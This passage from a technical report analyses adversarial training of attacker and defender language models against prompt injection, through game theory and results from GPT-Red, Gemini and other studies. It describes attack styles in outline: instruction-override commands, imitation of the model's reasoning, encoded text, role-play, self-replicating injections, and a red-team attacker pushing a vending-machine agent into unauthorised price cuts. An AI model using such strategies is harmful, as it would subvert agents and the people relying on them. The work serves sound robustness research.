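The evidence about training dynamics comes mainly from the controlled runs. In these, the defender had a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a code, and the attacker wrote a lower-ranking message to try to make it disobey. The attack success rate rose as the attacker found a strategy, dipped when the defender learned to resist it, and recovered when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues regard this pattern as healthy learning.

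An attacker and defender that only cycled through the same strategies would produce a similar curve. In matching pennies, the success rate is 50 + 40xy per cent, which rises and falls twice per cycle although neither player improves. We therefore cannot tell from the curve alone whether a strategy is new or an old one has returned.

Testing saved attackers against saved defenders can reveal cycling. Suppose the matching-pennies pair circles at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, and a team saves both players every quarter lap. Against the defender with x = 1, the four attackers from one lap succeed 50, 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, and the next lap repeats these figures. In OpenAI's run, however, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, which is good evidence against simple cycling on the attacker's side. The order in which attacks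 emerged also supports this. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

The test could still miss some cycling if an attacker rotates among styles while improving at all of them, because the improvement would hide the rotation. If the saved attackers could query each defender before attacking, they could also rediscover whichever style worked against it. Their scores would then reflect better searching, whether or not they remembered old attacks.

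The defender's robustness to direct injections on held-out tests also rose almost throughout the run, whereas a cycling defender should sometimes become less robust. Wallace and colleagues compared the learning attacker with frozen attackers, some of which could query the defender. Training against the learning attacker improved the defender fastest and made it the most robust. MAGIC's ablation had the opposite result on most safety measures, so the value of a learning attacker seems to depend on the training loop.

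Some of the attacker's successes came from flaws in the scoring. Attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions, where a reasonable reply could be scored as a violation. A rise in the success rate may therefore come partly from attackers learning how the automatic checks work.

### Why several defenders lead to more varied attacks

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. As in Tava's runs, nothing in the reward favoured variety. Training only the attacker had a similar effect. The attacker became better against the defender it trained with, but it became worse against others and repeated itself more often, much like the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender.

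Adding defenders helps most if the attacker can tell them apart. Suppose the attacker in the two-style game faces one of two defenders, chosen by a coin toss. One guards against encoded text and the other against role-play. Each style succeeds 10 per cent of the time against the defender that guards against it and 90 per cent against the other. An attacker that cannot identify its opponent averages 50 per cent with any mixture of styles, so keeping both gives it no advantage.

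Now suppose the attacker first tries role-play on the defender it faces. The attacker uses role-play again if it works and switches to encoded text if it fails.

| Trials before the real attack | Success rate of the real attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3, following the majority | 88% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

The attacker now benefits from knowing both styles and learning when to use each. Wallace and colleagues found signs of this in an early GPT-Red run against nine frozen defenders, where the attacker learned to examine its target and adapt. When they replayed attacks that had succeeded against one defender on the other eight, many did not transfer well.

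The example also shows that randomised defence is weaker when the choice is fixed for each user. A defender that chooses randomly between the two kinds of hardening for every reply limits the attacker to a 50 per cent success rate, because earlier attempts do not help the attacker predict the next choice. But if a developer permanently assigns each user one of two models, an attacker can work out which model it faces and succeed almost 90 per cent of the time.

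### From fictitious play to response oracles

The theory of training against a collection of opponents began with fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the two players' averages approach an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. As with the other average-iterate results, the strategies played in the latest round may not approach one.

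In the two-style game, every defender that fictitious play produces guards against only one style, so an attack in the other style succeeds against it 90 per cent of the time. But if a defender is chosen at random from the first 100 for each reply, no attack succeeds more than about 58 per cent of the time. With the first 10,000 defenders, the limit falls to about 51 per cent.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to neural networks with policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a good reply to a given mixture of opponents. The method keeps a population of models for each player and repeats three steps:

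1. Play every attacker in the population against every defender and record the results in a table.
2. Use the table to assign each model a probability.
3. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, train a new defender in the same way, and add both to the populations.

The choice of probabilities determines the method, and several older methods turn out to be special cases.

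| Method | Opponents that a new model trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent that is currently learning |
| Iterated best response | The latest finished opponent |
| Fictitious play | All earlier opponents, equally often |
| Double oracle | The equilibrium mixture of earlier opponents |

Double oracle solves the two-style game in two rounds from any pair of starting strategies, because it only has to add the missing ones. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every strategy in the game. That is impossible with text, so the method's practical value depends on whether a small population can cover most of the strategies that matter.

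Lanctot and colleagues developed their method because independent learners can overfit to the opponents they train with. Training against an equilibrium mixture can cause a similar problem, because the new model never meets opponents that the equilibrium leaves out and may handle them badly. They therefore give every model in the population at least a small probability in the mixture.

The language-model loops roughly fit the same scheme. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam resemble independent learning, and MAGIC's long turns resemble iterated best response. If GPT-Red's final run used frozen defenders, it was one oracle step for the attacker. This comparison is an inference. Wallace and colleagues name no equilibrium and offer no convergence proof. They hope that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model, so a loop that converged would no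 longer be useful for that purpose.

OpenAI used precursors of GPT-Red to train several earlier models, so successive releases can be seen as a slower version of the same game. Whether this is safe depends on what each new defender trains against. Suppose every new attacker trains against all past defenders, while every new defender trains only against the newest attacker. In the two-style game, the attacker picks the style that past defenders have guarded against least, and the new defender then guards only against that style. The defenders keep switching between styles, and whichever defender the developer releases fails 90 per cent of the time against the style it doesn't guard against.

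A developer can avoid this switching by keeping old attacks in the training data. The switching would also stop if one model could guard against both styles at once. In tests, GPT-5.6 showed no sign of forgetting old attacks, since it was more robust than GPT-5.1 even on attacks collected from past runs.

### Populations in the Red Teaming Game

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied response oracles to language models well before GPT-Red. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they explicitly aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium. In their Red Teaming Game, an attacker and a defender, each with 3 billion parameters, hold a three-round conversation. The first prompt comes from a set written by people, and the attacker writes the other two. A separate model scores the toxicity of each reply, and scores above zero count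 as harmful. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

The convergence result relies on a generalised form of fictitious play that tolerates imperfect replies. It requires a concave measure of variety, a bonus that shrinks to zero, and trained replies that come close enough to the best ones. Reinforcement learning on a language model can't ensure the last condition. The result also covers only the mixture of models, not any single one.

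Over 15 iterations, the measured exploitability summed over both players fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale. The final figure is better read as a lower bound on the distance from equilibrium, because a better attacker than training could produce would reveal a larger gap.

The matches between saved models show that both sides improved. The success rate of the human-written prompts fell from 52 to 1 per cent as the defenders improved, and the last attackers raised the success rate against an untrained defender from 40 to 70 per cent. When the last attackers met the last defenders, about 10 per cent of attacks succeeded.

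Ma and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender, each against a fixed opponent, and then tested each against a model from the population.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against this attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | The same trained defender | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| The same trained attacker | From the population | −6.90 |

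Each specialist beat only the opponent it had trained against. The population's attackers also did better against models from outside the game. In the third round, an attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded 56 per cent of the time against OpenChat-3.5, compared with 19 per cent for an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Against the safer Llama-2-7B, the figures were 11 and 4 per cent.

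Ma and colleagues also connect their results to the "spinning top" hypothesis, in which players of middling skill often beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, but the best players rarely do. The game is then widest in the middle, like a top, and a learner needs a varied population to get past that part. They cite the variance of the payoffs, which rose and then fell during training. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because the variance would also fall if the defenders became strong enough to resist most attacks.

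### Search as a fast reply

GPT-Red's ability to query the defender may matter as much as the population. The attacker writes a draft to a file and sends it to the defender through a tool. The tool returns the defender's response, the verdicts of automatic judges, and sometimes the probabilities that the defender gave to each token. The attacker can then revise the draft or write a program that tests many variants. Wallace and colleagues found that a frozen attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

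In terms of the earlier theory, this search lets the attacker act as a fast follower without changing its weights. Wallace and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from the fact that the defender's weights stay fixed while the attacker searches. The submitted attack is therefore a reply to the current defender, even if the attacker's weights have adapted little to it. A timescale ratio that compares only how fast the two models' weights change would not include this effect.

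Matching pennies shows how search can stop the circling. Let the attacker's weights supply an opening draft y, and let the search improve it to y + kx, where k measures how far the search goes. With very small steps,

x changes at the rate −y − kx, and y at the rate x.

The new term −kx pulls the defender towards zero, so the players spiral inwards for any positive k. The optimistic and extragradient updates add a similar pull by changing the update rule, but here the attacker's search produces it.

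Search has an even clearer effect in game A, where equal learners leave the local minimax point. The attacker's best reply there is 4x. Suppose search moves the draft a share s of the way to that reply, and the attacker learns from the result of the whole search. At equal learning speeds, the trace and determinant become

trace = 1 − 8s − (1 − s)²/2 and determinant = 7(1 − s)²/2.

For s below 1 the determinant is positive, and the trace is negative once s exceeds √50 − 7, or about 0.07. The point is therefore stable if the search covers just over 7 per cent of the distance to the best reply. Without search, it was stable only if the attacker's weights learned more than twice as fast as the defender's. In game B, a search wide enough to try y = 2 would find the harmful attack that local training misses.

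Real searches are far less reliable than this, because GPT-Red has a limited number of queries and can only test attacks it generates. Even a perfect search would not supply the response term from the duopoly example. That term can remain in tasks that also reward the defender for completing its work.

Training also makes the attacker better at searching for attacks. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then made the real agent carry out three unauthorised actions, including a large price cut. An attacker can therefore do its searching on a simulated copy, and the defender's operator may see only the final attack.

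### How robust GPT-5.6 became

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that resembled its training data to varying degrees. The figure for GPT-Red's direct injections comes from OpenAI and applies to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Share of attacks that GPT-5.6 withstood |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios held out of training | More than 96% |
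| Stored direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and a whole area of work | Just over 50% to 89% |
| Human-written attacks from a public competition | 100%, after correction of one grading error |

Some of these gains are very large. GPT-5.1, for example, had withstood only 5.2 per cent of the attacks that imitate its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and does not achieve its robustness by refusing legitimate requests.

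The fourth row is the hardest test of generalisation. In one part of it, Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area and kept all agentic coding tasks out of the injection training. The lower scores suggest that the defence still works against unfamiliar attacks, but much less well. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks account for some of the remaining failures.

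The second row corresponds to an attack success rate below 4 per cent. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during this exercise, which makes it a better test than replaying stored attacks. But the rate is an average over attempts, and a real attacker may make many. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 34 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The rate is also not directly comparable with GPT-Red's result against GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios rather than attempts. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of those scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers.

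The attacker in this test had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, though its search could adapt to GPT-5.6. The result therefore does not measure exploitability, which would require training the attacker against GPT-5.6 until it stopped improving. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

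The attacker's list of goals is another limit. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a new kind of prompt injection that makes an agent copy it into the agent's own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the company found these injections in June, during GPT-5.6's adversarial training, after giving the attacker the added goal of making injections reproduce, and it will include that goal when it trains future models. The goals determine the payoff f, so each new goal changes the game, and an attacker that rarely succeeds at the old goals may still succeed often at the new one.

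## Testing a finished defender with new attackers

A flat training curve is consistent with all the outcomes described so far. The attack success rate can level off at an equilibrium or a spurious fixed point, and if training cycles, the average rate over each cycle stays level. The rate can also level off because the attacker stops finding new attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defence against prompt injections for ten rounds. When both players learned, the success rate fell from 29.4 to 3.2 per cent. When a fixed set of attacks replaced the attacker, it fell from 40.4 to 4.5 per cent within three rounds and then flattened, even though there was no learning attacker with which the defender could reach an equilibrium.

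A flat curve can mean that the defender has stopped training. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the defender updates only when at least four successful attacks are available, so a weak enough attacker leaves the defender unchanged.

Researchers could estimate the curvature of an image generator's loss at the end of training. This is much harder with large language models, so teams mostly have to test how the trained attacker and defender behave.

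### Exploitability as a number

If training on a zero-sum game ends at x₀ and y₀, the two players' exploitabilities add up to the duality gap, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium:

E(x₀, y₀) = max over y of f(x₀, y) − min over x of f(x, y₀).

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call this sum NashConv in *Approximate Exploitability* and divide it by the number of players. They note that the calculation doesn't require the value of the game, which is as hard to find as an optimal strategy.

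The first game in this report has success rates of 10, 60, 70 and 20 per cent. Suppose training stops when the defender hardens against role-play 70 per cent of the time and the attacker uses role-play half the time.

| Attacker | Defender | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Final | Final | 38% |
| Always uses encoded text (best reply) | Final | 48% |
| Final | Always hardens against role-play (best reply) | 35% |

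The attacker's logged success rate is 38 per cent, which is better for the defender than the equilibrium value of 40 per cent. But an attacker trained against this defender can reach 48 per cent, a gain of 10 points. The defender could gain 3 points, so E, the sum of the two gains, is 13 points.

A team that releases only the defender needs the worst-case harm φ(x₀), which is 48. E can be misleading for such a team. In game A, training settles at the origin if the attacker is fast enough. The attacker has nothing to gain there, and the origin is the safest choice for a defender that moves first. But if x can range from −1 to 1, E is ½ at the origin, because the defender could lower the harm by ½ by moving alone.

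### Why a real attacker gives only a lower bound

Finding φ(x₀) would require the best possible attacker. Any attacker a team tries does at most as much harm as that one, so its result is a lower bound on φ(x₀). In the example, a tester who tries only role-play measures a success rate of 28 per cent and finds no weakness.

The bound applies to the attacker's true success rate, not the measured rate. A judge's mistakes can make the measured rate too high, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A small sample can make it too high or too low. If none of 40 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent.

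Timbers and colleagues measured how far the lower bound from a learned attacker can fall below a player's true exploitability. Freezing one player turns the game into a single-player problem, so they used reinforcement learning and search to look for the best reply. In two small games where they could compute the exact exploitability, the learned replies found between 86 and almost 100 per cent of it. In a larger poker game, the learned method found 69 per cent of the exploitability of a player that always calls, while a hand-designed method found 99 per cent. Against a player that acts at random, the learned method found 99 per cent and the hand-designed one 65. A tester should therefore try several kinds of attacker and report the highest result.

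Old attacks also belong in the set used to test the defender. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, combined eight defences with three attack methods. Attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as attacks optimised against the undefended one in 16 of the 24 cases, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker a poor signal to learn from while leaving the model vulnerable.

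A low success rate can thus come from a strong defender or a weak attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites evidence that optimisation-based attacks work less well on larger and newer models, which could likewise mean that the models are more robust or that the attacks are too weak. *ApproxED* (2023) trains players to minimise an estimate of their exploitability. The estimate depends on learned replies, so a low value could mean that a player is hard to exploit or that the replies are weak. The population method of Ma and colleagues has a similar limit, because its equilibrium condition covers only mixtures of models already in the two populations.

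### What each outcome predicts

The table assumes a zero-sum game and small gradient steps. The Nash column describes a strict global equilibrium. If the equilibrium is only local, an attacker very different from the trained one may still gain, and separate training runs may end at different points.

| Test | Nash equilibrium | Local minimax point, not Nash | Cycle | Spurious fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
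| Train a new attacker against the frozen defender | No gain | No gain from small changes; a very different attacker may gain | Usually a gain, depending on where in the lap training stopped | Immediate gain if the old attacker was not at a local best reply |
| Replay old attacks on later defenders | They do no better than the latest attack | The same, for attacks close to the latest one | Attacks that had stopped working succeed again | They can do better than the latest attack |
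| Continue with a faster attacker | The pair stays | The pair stays | The pair keeps moving | The pair leaves once the attacker is fast enough |
| Continue with a slower attacker | The pair stays | The pair leaves once the attacker is slow enough | The pair keeps moving | The pair may stay or leave |
| Restart from other seeds | Same success rate in every run | Worst-case harm may differ between runs | Final harm varies with the stopping time | Runs may end at different points |

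Of the tests here, only changing the speed separates a Nash equilibrium from a local minimax point. Training a new defender against the frozen attacker would also separate them, because the new defender does better than the old one at a local minimax point but not at a Nash equilibrium. A team that continues a run should restore the original learning rate, because a rate that the schedule has cut can keep any pair still. It should also allow many steps, because near the threshold the players move away from the point slowly.

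For replays, *DACE* defines a forgetting statistic:

F(t₀, t) = average over attacks from time t₀ of (success rate at time t − success rate at time t₀).

In matching pennies, an attacker who always uses role-play succeeds 10 per cent of the time against a defender that guards fully against it. Half a cycle later, the defender guards against encoded text instead, so the same attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time and F is 80 points. The result is different at a spurious fixed point, such as the one in game B. There the defender ends at x = 0, where the harm is y²/4, so every earlier attack does more harm than the final one at y = 0.

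The prediction for restarts follows from comparing two Nash equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). The first defender can't gain by switching to x₂, so f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁). The second attacker can't gain by switching to y₁, so f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₂). Swapping the labels gives the reverse inequalities, so all four values are equal. A team can therefore pair the attacker from one run with the defender from another. If the success rate changes by more than sampling error, at least one run did not reach a global equilibrium.

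Few teams publish results from repeated training runs, and a "seed" is not always a separate training run. *Learning to Attack and Defend* averages its ablations over three seeds, and removing any component raised the attack success rate and tended to widen the spread between seeds. The three seeds in *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) are repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they can't show whether another training run would produce a similar model.

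### What replays can miss

Teams can extend the replay test to a grid in which every saved attacker is tested against every saved defender. Wallace and colleagues did this and found that GPT-Red's later attackers were almost always stronger. *FORK* (2026) built such a grid for a guardrail that protects an AI agent. The attack success rate, averaged over the saved attackers, fell from 51.0 per cent against the initial guardrail to 36.5 per cent after one update and 32.7 per cent after two. Each new attacker still raised the success rate against the guardrail it faced, but only by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points, or one to three of the 65 tasks. Against one later guardrail, an early attacker did better than two newer ones, which is consistent with forgetting, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

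Old attacks may also keep working after the defender updates. If a defender's updates change which attacks succeed, then after each update, attacks that resemble earlier successes should lose some of their advantage over attacks that resemble earlier failures. Tava found no such loss. The advantage in success rate was 14.1 points just after a defender update and 12.7 points when the defender had not changed, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3 points. A defender like this is neither cycling nor at an equilibrium, because its updates barely change which attacks succeed.

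A defender can pass the replay test and still be easy to beat. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, starting from KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Go suits this experiment because it is zero-sum and every game has a clear winner. With modest search per move, each defender usually beat its latest attacker and all earlier ones, so the training showed no sign of cycling.

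Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the final defender, without access to the intermediate ones. The new attacker won 81 per cent of games after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. When the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, this attacker won only 4 per cent. Extra search had less effect on the last attacker from the nine rounds, which still won 42 per cent of games when the defender searched far more positions than that.

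The same experiment shows that a weak attacker can make a defender look more robust than it is. Three of the attackers did poorly against the defenders they trained on, but the last attacker beat all three defenders. From this, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local optima.

*AdvSim2Real* tests a defender against both attackers saved from training and one that took no part in it. Hashmi and colleagues trained a small web agent over three rounds against attackers that plant instructions on web pages, and measured how often the agent finished its task under attack. Against the three saved attackers, the average rose from 54.3 to 57.5 per cent, with a gain of 5.8 points against the oldest attacker but only 1.1 against the newest. Against the outside attacker, the frontier model Kimi-K3, the agent finished 29.7, 30.3 and 30.7 per cent of tasks after the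 three rounds. Tests against the saved attackers alone would not have revealed this low completion rate or its lack of improvement.

### New attacks on old defences

Google DeepMind had a similar result with a model it was preparing for release. Shi and colleagues generated prompt injections that worked, then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. They first tested it on 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often, in per cent, the best attack from each method stole a passport number.

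| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, so the training helped. But the strongest attack on the calendar tool, which the training data left out, still worked almost every time. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. Adapting the attacks accounts for only part of the gap between 18 and 94.6 per cent, because the stored prompts covered other tools and the table reports only each method's best attack. The training and the tests also used the same attack methods, so the results don't show how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

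Nasr and colleagues applied this kind of test to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and a competition with more than 500 participants, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Against most of the defences, more than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The benchmarks differ from one defence to another, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

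Three of the 12 defences trained a model on attacks. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 2 per cent of the time in a static test and 96 per cent of the time under search. Attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded in every case tested. These defences had learned from attacks prepared beforehand, so we can learn little from their failure about players that train against each other. Data Sentinel, a detector, is closer to this report's subject because its developers trained it with a minimax objective. They had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attacker bypassed it every time.

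Few attacks in static tests now succeed against trained defences, which makes the defences hard to compare. *SecPO* (2026) reports no successful attacks on two static benchmarks, compared with 2.2 and 4.8 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. It also tests with an adaptive search of up to 800 attempts.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defender

A high success rate during red-teaming doesn't guarantee useful training data either. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by training each against a frozen model on 560 tasks and keeping every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

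He and colleagues then trained defenders on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of correct behaviour. They tested each defender on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks it had not seen. The table shows how many tasks the strongest of the three attacks succeeded on.

| Defender | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
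| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defender in three of four cases. Only the first row shows a sizeable gap, and with 40 tasks even that could be due to chance. The two Llama collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows hardly test the claim. In the first row, the more robust defender was also less useful, finishing 54.6 per cent of ordinary tasks compared with 60.8 per cent for the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against the unprotected Qwen model.

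The proposed explanation is that both attackers reused a few strategies in new wording. To test it, He and colleagues used a language model to rate, on a scale of 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. For both attackers, the score stopped rising early in training. When the researchers rewarded an attacker for successful attacks that used new strategies, the score kept rising, to about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. Defenders trained with the full PIPETTE method, which also changes how the defender trains, let adaptive attacks through on at most 10 per cent of the 40 tasks.

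The attackers here faced a frozen model, so the experiment did not test which equilibrium training reaches, but its result matters for both training and testing. An attacker that breaks many tasks with one strategy explores little of the defender's behaviour, so if it fails against a finished defender, that is only weak evidence that the defender is safe.

### Does a new attacker's success refute convergence?

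A new attacker that uses a style absent from training is playing a different game, so its success doesn't show that training failed to reach equilibrium. Suppose the defender in the two-style game is exactly at equilibrium, where 40 per cent of attacks succeed. If a third style that was never part of training succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the original attacker and defender are still at the equilibrium of the two-style game. Similarly, the multi-turn X-Teaming attacks on Self-RedTeam's defenders don't show that its single-turn game failed to converge.

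This reply is correct, but it defends only the claim about convergence. A test of that claim should train the new attacker under the original rules, with the same seed requests, judge, penalties and number of turns, and change only its initial weights and how long it trains. Hashmi and colleagues came fairly close to this with Kimi-K3, which they gave the same interface and the same limit of one injection as the saved attackers. But the attackers in the tests could react to what the agent did, while during training they chose their injections in advance.

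The objection that a new attacker used more computing power is weaker, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't limit how hard a player may search for a better strategy. If an attacker that follows the rules does better by training for longer, the pair was not at a global equilibrium, though it may have been at a local one.

A developer may care more about how difficult an attack is than about whether one exists. Timbers and colleagues give the example of two chess programs, one that loses only to a particularly clever line of play and one that always resigns. Both are fully exploitable, but the first is much harder to exploit, so they suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues use that measure as one of their definitions of robustness.

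*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows that a defence can make an attack require more compute without removing the weakness. After KataGo's developers trained it to resist a known attack, the old attacker stopped winning. A further 1,155 GPU-days of training raised the attacker's win rate to 47 per cent, though it used more compute per win than against the original program. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster should not count as secure.
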